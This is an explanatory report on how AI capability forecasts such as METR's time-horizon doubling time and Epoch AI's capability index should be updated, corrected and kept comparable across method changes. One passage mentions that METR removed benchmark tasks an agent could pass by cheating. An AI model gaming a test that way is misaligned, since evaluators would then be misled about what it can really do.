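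In AI forecasting, the null hypothesis is that the doubling time has not changed, just as in a drug trial it is that the drug has no effect. An analyst who tests for a change after each of ten new models has roughly a one in five chance of reporting a speedup or slowdown that never happened.

Cochrane (2017) also described the opposite mistake, a type II error, in which reviewers conclude that a treatment doesn't work before they have enough data to detect a benefit.

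Sequential methods, developed for clinical trials, control both kinds of error. Before the first look, researchers set a stopping rule by choosing the acceptable error rates, the smallest effect that would matter, and how strongly to guard against stopping too soon. One common form, called alpha spending, divides the 5% false-positive rate among the planned looks. Under O'Brien and Fleming's popular scheme, a trial with five looks needs a result 4.56 standard errors from zero to stop at the first look. The requirement then falls to 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and finally 2.04, slightly above the 1.96 that a single test would need.

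Cochrane nevertheless discourages authors from using these methods for the main analysis of an updated review. Its statistical panel, whose statement Schmid and Chandler, in *Should Cochrane apply error-adjustment methods when conducting repeated meta-analyses?*, first drafted, gave several reasons:

- Each version should present the best evidence available at that time, and what the authors concluded last year or plan to do next year has no bearing on it.
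- Authors should report how large an effect is and how uncertain they are, without declaring it present or absent.
- Reviewers don't control when trials appear, so they can't plan a series of looks. If no more trials come, they will have made an adjustment for nothing.
- Different readers make different decisions from the same review, and no single stopping rule suits them all.
- The methods have technical problems when the true effect differs between trials. New trials that disagree with the old ones can widen the interval, so that a review seems to contain less information than before.

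Cochrane allows two exceptions. Researchers who plan a series of trials together may use sequential methods for the main analysis, and other authors may add them as a secondary analysis if they describe it fully in the protocol.

*Statistical methods for reliably updating meta-analyses* reports a Cochrane-funded project in which Simmonds applied several methods to recently updated reviews and simulated data. He found that ordinary updating raises the risk of findings that later updates overturn, and that the risk is substantial when trials are few or disagree strongly. Only sequential methods, and possibly Bayesian ones, reduced this risk, but reviewers using them needed more trials or more updates to reach a firm conclusion.

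The two positions mostly concern different outputs. If METR publishes "131 days" with an interval, that is an estimate, and Cochrane's advice fits it well. METR should publish its best current value, however many times it has already analysed the data. But the claim that progress has sped up is a yes-or-no verdict, as is the judgement that a company has crossed its own safety threshold. Somebody who checks for such a crossing every few months has the problem Simmonds described.

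Two of Cochrane's objections are also weaker for AI. An evaluator has some control over when it tests models, so it can plan its analyses in advance, and a safety threshold informs one known decision. The objection about variation still holds, because individual models vary widely around any trend.

Newer methods let researchers check the evidence at any time, without a planned schedule. Seidler and colleagues describe one such method, ALL-IN meta-analysis, which uses e-values. An e-value measures the evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the e-value averages no more than 1, and the chance that a running e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. The method has less statistical power, so it needs more data to detect a real effect. Researchers have fully carried out only one ALL-IN analysis, which covered six trials of vaccination during the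 COVID-19 pandemic.

### When only striking news prompts an update

A forecast producer with little time may update an estimate only when something remarkable happens, which causes the same bias as starting a medical review just after a striking trial.

An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose time horizons double every four months, an evaluator tests one model a month, and models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The evaluator refits the trend only when a new model is more than one standard deviation above it. Such a model is on average about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.76 doublings, above the trend. If the fit includes ten models and the other nine lie on the trend, the evaluator will estimate a doubling time of about 3.4 months instead of the true 4.

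Ordinary models released afterwards would bring the estimate back towards four months, but they don't prompt an update, so the published figure stays at 3.4 months until another exceptional model arrives. Readers who follow the series see repeated accelerations even though the pace never changes.

Deciding beforehand which models each update will cover is a better remedy than refusing to update after big news, when people most want a new number and the change may be real. Seidler and colleagues similarly advise reviewers of trials to name the studies in advance, wait until those have data, explain any that are missing, and not proceed just because they have reached a target sample size. For an AI trend, the evaluator would include every listed model released by a cut-off date, including the disappointing ones. If striking news leads to an early update, the evaluator should state this in the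 notice and check at the next scheduled update whether the result has lasted.

### What forecasting tournaments found

When an estimate rests on judgement, the forecaster also has to decide how far to move it. The best evidence on this comes from forecasting tournaments, in which participants give probabilities for events such as a government falling by a certain date, revise them whenever they like, and receive a score once the outcome is known.

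*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. It measured how often people updated, how far they moved each time, and how often they re-entered their earlier forecast. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less skilled forecasters tended either to confirm their first judgement or to make rare, large changes.

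Frequent updaters also looked at more information and scored higher on tests of knowledge and open-mindedness, so their accuracy doesn't prove that updating more often would improve a poor forecaster. Those who updated in small steps were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better, and a good first forecast needs little correction. The training that organisers gave some participants is stronger evidence that updating in small steps helps, because it improved accuracy partly through smaller updates.

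Most tournament questions resolve within months, so participants learn from their scores, while a forecast of full automation may go unscored for years. The tournament results support regular small revisions, but a single report can still justify a large revision to an AI timeline.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a test of whether a forecaster moves too much. It measures uncertainty about an event with probability p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero once the answer is known. If a forecaster responds correctly to evidence, the squared changes in the forecast should add up, on average, to the uncertainty removed. For a forecast that starts at 50%, they should therefore average a total of 0.25 by the time the question resolves. Each move from 50% to 70% or back adds 0.04, so six such moves add 0.24 and leave the forecaster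 no more certain than at the start.

A single forecast can exceed the budget by chance, so the test needs many questions. Even a small group can use a simpler check that follows from the same mathematics. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. If the probability of some milestone by 2030 has risen at each of the last six updates, the forecasters have probably been reacting too little to each piece of evidence. The check works better on probabilities for a fixed date than on median dates, since a median can move later just because the event hasn't happened yet. A group using this check should therefore publish a few fixed-date probabilities in every update along with its medians.

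### A trigger policy worked with numbers

The policy below is an illustration with invented data, and no organisation uses it. A producer publishes a doubling time in January from 12 record-setting models, released one every two months. The models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The fitted doubling time is 131 days, with a 95% interval of 109 to 164 days. The producer commits to these rules:

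- Every month, staff list new models, reported errors and changes in upstream inputs, and post a dated notice even if they found nothing.
- Every quarter, on a fixed date, they refit the trend to all listed models released at least 30 days earlier. They publish the result as a new version, however small the change.
- They refit early if two new models in a row fall outside the 90% prediction interval on the same side.
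- They correct a discovered error within a week. If an upstream input changes, they decide within a month whether it affects the result, and publish the answer.
- They introduce a new method only at a quarterly refit, and publish the old method's result beside the new one.
- If an official body is about to rely on the figure, they run the monthly check at once.
- They announce a change of pace only if the total change since January exceeds 2.4 times its own standard error.
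- The separate figure for the longest time horizon carries an expiry date 77 days after measurement, when they expect the true value to be 50% higher.

Two months later, a new model is released with a horizon 0.6 doublings above the trend, or about 1.5 times the predicted value. This is within the prediction interval, which runs from just under half the predicted value to just over double, so no early refit is needed. At the quarterly refit, the estimated doubling time falls from 131 to 126 days. This change is about one standard error by the formula for estimates that share data, so the producer publishes 126 days without claiming that progress has sped up.

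The early-refit rule requires two models in a row outside the 90% interval on the same side, because a single one can easily occur by chance. With six new models a year and no real change, a one-model rule would trigger a refit in about 47% of years, compared with about 3% for the two-model rule. The announcement threshold is 2.4 instead of the usual 1.96 because the producer checks four times a year, and the higher threshold keeps the chance of a false announcement in a year near 5%.

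Applying the upstream rule will often leave an estimate unchanged. Correcting a uniform error in the human completion times, for example, would change the longest horizon but leave the doubling time at 131 days.

These protections also make the policy slow to recognise a real change. Suppose the true doubling time dropped to 90 days just after the January release. After six months and three new models, the refit would give about 123 days on average. After a year it would give about 115 days, a change of only about 1.8 standard errors, which is below the threshold for an announcement. The early-refit rule wouldn't help much, because typical new models wouldn't reach the edge of the January prediction interval for about a year.

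The quarterly versions would at least move in the right direction, and readers could see each step. To detect a speedup sooner, the producer could test more models, which reduces the noise, or publish a second trend fitted only to recent models, which responds faster but has a wider interval. It could also lower the announcement threshold and accept more false alarms. If a company uses the figure to decide when to tighten its safeguards, missing a real speedup could do much more harm than a false alarm, so a threshold well below 2.4 may be the better choice.

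## How METR separates new evidence from changed methods

METR changed how it measures time horizons three times in 2026. It rebuilt its set of tasks in January, corrected an error in its curve-fitting in March, and released a set of much longer tasks in November. New AI models came out between these changes, so when the published doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, readers had to work out whether AI progress had sped up or the measurement had changed.

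### From task results to a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The calculation starts from a set of tasks. The version METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, grouped by similarity into 79 families. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks an attempt as a pass or a fail.

Every task has a length t, the time a skilled person needs for it. METR usually has about four people attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of 1 hour and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours. For 29% of the tasks, too few people succeeded or the timings were invalid, so METR uses an expert's estimate. A co-author of the original paper noted in January that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would have made the times about 25% longer (METR, 2026).

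METR then runs each AI agent on each task several times, records the share of attempts that pass, and fits a curve for that agent. The curve gives the probability p that the agent completes a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The parameter h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply the curve falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to read as odds, p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β. An 80% chance means odds of 4, which gives:

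80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, and its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. Those values imply a β of about 0.6. The resulting curve gives the model a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task and a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour task, which is as long as any task in the set.

Both horizons come from the same two parameters, so the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. If an agent improves only on long tasks, its curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though the agent has not become worse at any task.

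METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable by maximising Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)], where S is the share of attempts that passed. The weight w is 1/√n for a task in a family of n tasks, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

METR calculates the 95% interval with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. METR draws task families at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, allowing repeats each time, and refits the curve. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. It shows how much the horizon might differ if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind. It doesn't account for errors in the human times, a badly chosen curve or mistakes in the code.

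METR fits each agent separately, so testing a new model doesn't change any older model's time horizon. If an old model's horizon has changed, METR must have changed the tasks, the software or the analysis, or run the model again. A change in the doubling time is harder to interpret, because it can come from a new record-setting model or from new estimates for the old ones. METR calculates the doubling time from the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date.

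### Time Horizon 1.1

By late 2025 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. Most tasks in the original calculation took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's February progress report (METR, 2026). In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which changed both the tasks and the software that runs them.

METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 of the tasks it kept, changing the instructions for some and the human completion time for others. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or tasks that an agent could pass by cheating. Only 102 of the 228 tasks carried over unchanged. The number of tasks that take a person 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

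The new software was Inspect, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. It replaced Vivaria, which METR had built for itself in 2023.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and some were so far behind the record at release that they would hardly affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different set-up. METR had run the new tasks on o1-preview and an early GPT-4 before OpenAI withdrew those models, but it used the old software, so the new series mixes two set-ups.

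The table shows seven of the re-estimated models, with horizons in minutes and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
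| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

METR said the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals. The November 2023 GPT-4 is an exception, with a new estimate of 3.6 minutes, below its old lower limit of 4.0.

The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which makes the trend steeper. For example, the November 2023 GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out about 750 days apart. Between them, the horizon grew 34-fold under the old values, or one doubling every 147 days, and 89-fold under the new values, or one doubling every 116 days.

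METR's own estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell by about the same proportion, from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). That is 21% shorter, which means about 26% more doublings a year. The horizon would grow sevenfold in a year at the new rate, compared with 4.6-fold at the old one.

Almost none of this change came from new AI models, because the two fits cover mostly the same ones. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and acknowledged "this slight change in the quantity being estimated". The January release therefore changed the series' method and, slightly, its definition. The new doubling time is just inside the old interval. METR pointed out that this is less reassuring than it looks, because the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the old and new sets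 share many tasks.

### Why the long-run figure hardly moved

METR also publishes a doubling time for the whole period since 2019. This was 195.8 days in the old series and 196.5 in the new one. METR calculated the second figure from its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and its new estimates for later models.

The doubling time is stable partly because the series is long. GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are about 2,475 days apart, which is 12.6 doublings at 196 days each. Raising the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 by 11% adds only 0.15 of a doubling, which shortens the doubling time by about two days. Lowering the horizons of the GPT-4 models, which are well inside the period, changes the curvature of the series more than its slope. METR found that a straight line fitted the stitched series slightly less well.

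The other reason is that the three oldest points are identical in both series, and points at the far end of a line have the most influence on its slope. The series' agreement is therefore partly a result of how METR built the stitched series, so it doesn't independently confirm the long-run rate. If the old tasks had made GPT-2 look twice as capable as it was, a smaller error than the 57% revision to GPT-4 would suggest, correcting that would add one doubling and lower the long-run figure to about 182 days.

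### Splitting the change for single models

When a producer changes tasks and software together, it can measure each effect separately by running the same AI model with only one of them changed. METR did this for a few models. The horizons below are in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not published | 320 |
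| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |

For Claude Opus 4.5, changing the software lowered the horizon by 7%, from 289 to 270, and changing the tasks then raised it by 19%, to 320. For o3, the software change lowered the horizon by 17%, from 94 to 78, and the task change raised it by 55%, to the released value of 121. (METR's separate comparison of the two programs gives 119.)

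The fall for Claude Opus 4.5 is well within noise. METR compared the scores task by task and found significantly higher scores on the old software for only two of five models, o3 and GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which isn't in the table, rose 34%, from 122 to 164 minutes, when only the software changed. A 7% change in one model therefore means very little. The drop for o3 is probably real, and METR suspected that the old software's prompts and tools suited that model slightly better.

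The effect of the new tasks is harder to judge because METR didn't publish an interval for the difference between the old and new estimates. If the old and new task sets didn't overlap, the published intervals would put the 19% rise for Claude Opus 4.5 at about a quarter of a standard error and the 55% rise for o3 at about one standard error, so neither would be statistically significant. But the sets overlap heavily, so the real noise in the difference is smaller.

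The estimated effect of each change also depends on which change is made first. On the new tasks, switching o3 to the new software raised its horizon by 3%, from 116 to 119 minutes, whereas on the old tasks the same switch lowered it by 17%. If the tasks are changed first, they account for a rise of only 23%. The o3 figures therefore support the claim that the new tasks raised its horizon and the new software did not, but the new tasks could have raised it by anywhere from a quarter to a half.

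GPT-5 had the largest rise of any model in the release, at 55%, but METR did not publish how much of it came from tasks, software or chance.

### The regularization error

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a regularization mistake that had made every curve too flat. Its code had been maximising the fit to the data, multiplied by a constant C of 10, minus a penalty equal to the sum of the squared slopes β². At that value of C, the penalty was still strong enough to pull every β towards zero.

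A flat curve inflates a strong model's horizon, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent passes 73% of its attempts at two-hour tasks, odds of 2.7 to 1, and the curve has to pass through that point. If the slope β is 0.6, the curve falls to 50% at 10.5 hours, and if β is 0.66, it falls to 50% at 9.0 hours. A 10% steeper slope shortens the horizon by 14%, although the agent's results haven't changed.

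For weak models, flattening the curve has the opposite effect. Most of their data come from tasks they fail, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length. Flattening also lowered the 80% horizons of nearly all models. In a note dated 20 March, METR reported that the correction had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with smaller effects on older ones. METR made the correction by raising C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but with no practical effect.

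METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its page on 20 February. By 5 March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon fell by the full 20%, the February value would have been about 15 hours. An article from late February could have quoted that figure correctly and seemed wrong two weeks later.

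METR announced this correction on its main page in a single line: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." The entry gave the date and the type of error, but not the old values or which models changed, in which direction and by how much. METR also kept the name Time Horizon 1.1, so that label covers two sets of numbers. It published a fuller explanation 17 days later in the separate note. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so a skilled, patient reader could recover the old values.

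That list has 17 entries up to May 2026, and 15 of them record new models. The January release, Time Horizon 1.1, has no entry, although it changed some values much more than the correction did. METR describes it elsewhere on the page and links to its announcement. The page's answers to common questions were also out of date. In August 2026 they still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, although the January release had raised it to 3 hours 34 minutes.

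METR revised its time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 twice in four months. The estimate rose from 289 minutes in December 2025 to 320 in January 2026, then fell to 4.9 hours, or about 294 minutes. The second revision is presumably the correction, since the 8% fall is within the range METR gave. Someone who compared only the first and last values would miss both revisions.

### Other defensible choices

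In its March note, METR examined how much the horizons depended on choices that could reasonably have been made differently. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which was the strongest model at the time and so had the fewest tasks hard enough to pin down its curve.

The logistic curve assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very easy task, so an occasional failure on one flattens the whole curve. When METR treated Claude Opus 4.6 as having passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the better results lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 but nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours.

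About 15% of the tasks are public, and a developer could in principle have trained a model on them. Leaving those tasks out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the result mainly showed how much a few tasks can affect a horizon estimate.

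In the note, METR also estimates how noisy the human times are. It estimates that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of about four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that look longest, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this raises the horizons of the best models. To correct for this, METR added more noise, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with no noise.

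| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published | 12 hours |
| Every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes counted as a pass | 9 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The noise adjustment is the least certain of these. METR couldn't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. Using different curve shapes cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and in some cases doubled their 80% horizons. Changing the family weights or dropping the shortest tasks changed the results by less than 10%.

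METR stressed that the alternatives mostly stayed within its published interval and that the choice of tasks remained the largest source of uncertainty. That is fair, but nearly all of the alternatives lowered the headline figure. Treating the interval as symmetrical doubt around 12 hours would therefore overestimate the model, and METR's own evidence seems to fit a figure between 5 and 12 hours better.

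METR also compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting to the rest and predicting the omitted results. A logistic curve with one slope for all AI models predicted best. So METR was wrong to pull each model's slope towards zero, though pulling it towards the average would have been an improvement. METR kept separate slopes in its published figures.

### The November 2026 release

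Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for the November results of Kinniment and colleagues. That is about 110 days, 16% shorter than the 131 days in Time Horizon 1.1. In January, changing the tasks and software shortened the doubling time by 21% with almost the same AI models, so the new tasks alone could explain the November change, though progress may also have quickened. The comparison also depends on the trend's starting date. Time Horizon 1.1 gave 89 days for models released since 2024, and compared with that, 110 days looks like a slowdown. Faisal doesn't say which period the 3.6 months covers.

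METR can compare results from an old and a new set of tasks only through AI models that have attempted both, as the 14 re-estimated models did in January. Much longer tasks make this harder. A model with a four-minute horizon will fail nearly every week-long task, so running it on them would reveal almost nothing about how it compares with newer models. The comparison depends on models of medium ability and tasks they sometimes pass. The more the two sets overlap at that difficulty, the more of any change in the doubling time METR can attribute to the AI models rather than to the new tasks.

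The human times are also weaker evidence than before, because most of those in the new set are estimates, according to Faisal. By the figures in METR's March note, an estimate has a typical error of about 1.05 on the natural logarithmic scale, or a factor of nearly three, compared with about 0.39 for the average of four timings.

METR added some tasks that are not scored automatically. In one, AI models designed evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff scored them. Newsroom America reports that the staff judged none of them useful, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks measure something different from the older ones, so their results can't extend the old series, and METR has too few results to fit a trend.

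### Trend or levels

Outside researchers have re-estimated METR's horizons in several ways, and the recent doubling time has generally held up. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted a Bayesian model to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and got a doubling time of 4.3 months, which matches METR's 131 days. Moss warned that the model's interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months is too narrow because it treats the human task times as known. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler dropped that assumption and found nearly the same doubling time.

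These checks reuse METR's tasks and results, so any fault in those would affect the checks too. *BRIDGE* (2026) offers more independent support. It estimates the difficulty of tasks from AI models' results on several benchmarks, converts it to human time, and finds a doubling time of about six months. Like METR, it finds exponential growth. Its doubling time is close to METR's long-run estimate but longer than METR's estimate of 4.3 months since 2023.

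Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the data using a flexible curve, or spline, where METR assumes a straight line. They combined it with item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams, to estimate each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. They then tested two versions of this method on tasks left out of the fitting. Both versions did better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures of accuracy, and the shared-slope curve is a better predictor than the curve METR publishes.

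Levels changed most for six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new values are outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models. This pattern fits the earlier finding that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a slight change in a model's success rate produces a large change in its horizon, which may partly explain why the GPT-4 models' horizons fell so far in January.

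Nguyen and Fithian didn't challenge the exponential trend, since their fits don't use release dates. Their estimates of ability, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own horizon estimates do. They suggest that METR's published line may in effect be tracking ability, which has no units, more than the length of tasks in hours. If so, a steady rise in the line is good evidence that AI models are improving steadily on these tasks, but weaker evidence that the latest one can do exactly 12 hours of work.

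In METR's data, an AI model passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt in 83% of cases. If attempts were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. Running the same model on the same task again therefore adds less information than running it on a new task would.

The estimated horizons are sensitive to choices of method, which can raise or lower them. Counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer raises horizons by 28 to 47%, according to ErnestScribbler. The METR co-author argued for leaving failed attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. METR's adjustment for noise in the human times lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by about a quarter to two fifths. Both corrections have sensible arguments behind them. Until somebody settles whether to apply them, the horizon of the best model is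 uncertain by about a factor of two, whatever curve METR uses.

The 80% horizons are less reliable. METR's alternatives doubled some of the published values, and Moss thinks the 80% horizons are off by a factor of ten. They depend heavily on the slope of the curve, which the penalty distorted and occasional failures on easy tasks still distort.

Even if METR's time horizons are correct for its own tasks, they may be a poor guide to ordinary work. Faisal reports an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the time horizon on employees' real tasks at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. His extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher.

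The trend's one serious weakness is that an error in the human times would change the doubling time if it grew with task length, though a uniform error would not. If METR's estimates for long tasks were twice as high as they should be and its times for short tasks were right, recent models would seem to have gained one more doubling than they had. Over the 750 days between the November 2023 GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, removing one doubling would lengthen the doubling time from 131 days to about 159, close to the 165 that METR published before January.

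METR knows about this risk. In the January note, the co-author reported a colleague's concern that most of the longer tasks had no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could misrepresent how much progress had accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler argued that if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and the estimated doubling time would be too long.

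Extending the trend forward is even riskier. Moss fitted four curves that match METR's data equally well so far but give very different forecasts. The January note put the first one-month horizon (167 working hours) in 2030 by continuing the long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months. A horizon of one working week in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach one month in mid-2027. Timing people on even a few of the longest tasks would help show which rate to trust. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test whether more skilled people took the harder tasks.

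## How the Epoch Capabilities Index stays comparable after a refit

METR fits each AI agent's curve separately, whereas Epoch AI calculates all scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) together, so a new result for one model can change the score of another that nobody has tested for years. A score of 155 means the same thing in March and November only if the scale has not changed in between.

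### One curve for each benchmark

The index uses item response theory, the exam statistics that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's data, because it can compare students who have sat different papers. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the research behind it, which Google DeepMind funded and helped to carry out. The expected score of an AI model on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

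C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people need to complete it, while Epoch AI infers difficulty from AI models' results.

A benchmark's slope sets how sharply its scores separate models of different capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability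 on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

Most models have been tested on only a few of the benchmarks. Epoch AI reports 1,123 results for 147 models and 39 benchmarks in the launch version of autumn 2025, which is at most a fifth of the possible pairs. Models with scores on two benchmarks link those benchmarks. For example, Llama 2-7B was tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on a competition-level test, and other models were tested on both that test and FrontierMath. These links let the calculation put Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 on one scale, although they have no benchmark in common in this data.

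### Why a refit can move every score

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Expected scores would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by 10, or if they all doubled and the slopes halved. The data therefore can't determine where the scale's zero lies or how large its units are.

Epoch AI settles this in two steps. During the calculation it makes the difficulties add up to zero and keeps the geometric mean of the slopes at 1. These "raw" values depend on which benchmarks are in the set, so adding one hard benchmark shifts them all. Epoch AI then converts them with its two anchors. If s is the raw capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and g that of GPT-5, a model with raw capability x gets:

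score = 130 + 20 × (x − s) / (g − s)

Suppose the anchors are fixed at scores of 130 and 150 and have raw capabilities of 1.0 and 2.0. A third model with a raw capability of 3.0 then scores 130 + 20 × 2, or 170. If a refit multiplies every raw value by 1.5 and adds 0.4, the three values become 1.9, 3.4 and 4.9, and the third model still scores 170. Fixing the anchors' scores removes any change that scales and shifts all the raw values in the same way.

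The anchors don't keep scores comparable when an anchor's own raw capability changes. If new results raise GPT-5's raw capability from 2.0 to 2.2 and leave the others alone, the third model's score falls from 170 to 130 + 20 × 2 / 1.2, or about 163, even though its raw capability is still 3.0. One index point is one-twentieth of the raw capability gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so any revision of that gap rescales the whole index.

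The effect grows with distance from the lower anchor. If the raw gap between the anchors shrinks by 5%, a model at 140 gains about half a point, while one at 174 gains 2.3 points, roughly two months of progress at 14 points a year. A model at 92 loses 2 points. The best models move further from the anchors every year, so their scores will become more sensitive to small revisions in the estimates for those two old models.

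The gap can change when GPT-5 gets new results or when a benchmark is repaired. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers, so Epoch AI now rescales scores from that version so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. GPT-5's launch score of 27% would now count as 47%, unless Epoch AI has also run GPT-5 on the corrected version, in which case it uses only the newer result.

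### What has changed since the launch

The benchmark set has grown from 39 at launch to 41 by mid-2026 and then to 59, with scores for 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. One of the 59 is METR's time horizons, so a revision at METR can now change ECI scores. Anyone who cites the two as separate evidence of fast progress is counting some of the same data twice.

Epoch AI also changed how it defines a model's score. At launch, it scored each setting of a model separately. GPT-5 on medium reasoning effort was the anchor at 150, while GPT-5 on high effort scored 149.63. Epoch AI now gives each model one score, using its best result on each benchmark across effort settings and hosting companies to capture the upper end of what the model can do. It combines only versions with the same name and release date, so the May 2024 and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o stay separate.

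Taking a model's best result on each benchmark can give it a higher score than any one of its settings, because different settings may do best on different benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 138.59 at launch, or 140.63 with more thinking allowed. Its combined score soon afterwards was 143.84, though new results may account for some of that rise. The rule also changed the upper anchor, because the "GPT-5" set at 150 now combines GPT-5's best results on every benchmark.

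The table shows several models in three vintages of the index. The middle column comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the last comes from the index data Epoch AI froze for its September trend.

| AI model | Launch, autumn 2025 | Models up to December 2025 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-13B | 102.45 | 100.27 | 102.59 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.69 | 125.80 | 126.19 |
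| Claude Opus 4.1 | 138.59 and 140.63 | 143.84 | 144.44 |
| o3 | 144.14 and 144.25 | 146.76 | 147.06 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 and 149.63 | 150.00 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | not yet released | 152.03 | 153.31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not yet released | 152.88 | 151.73 |

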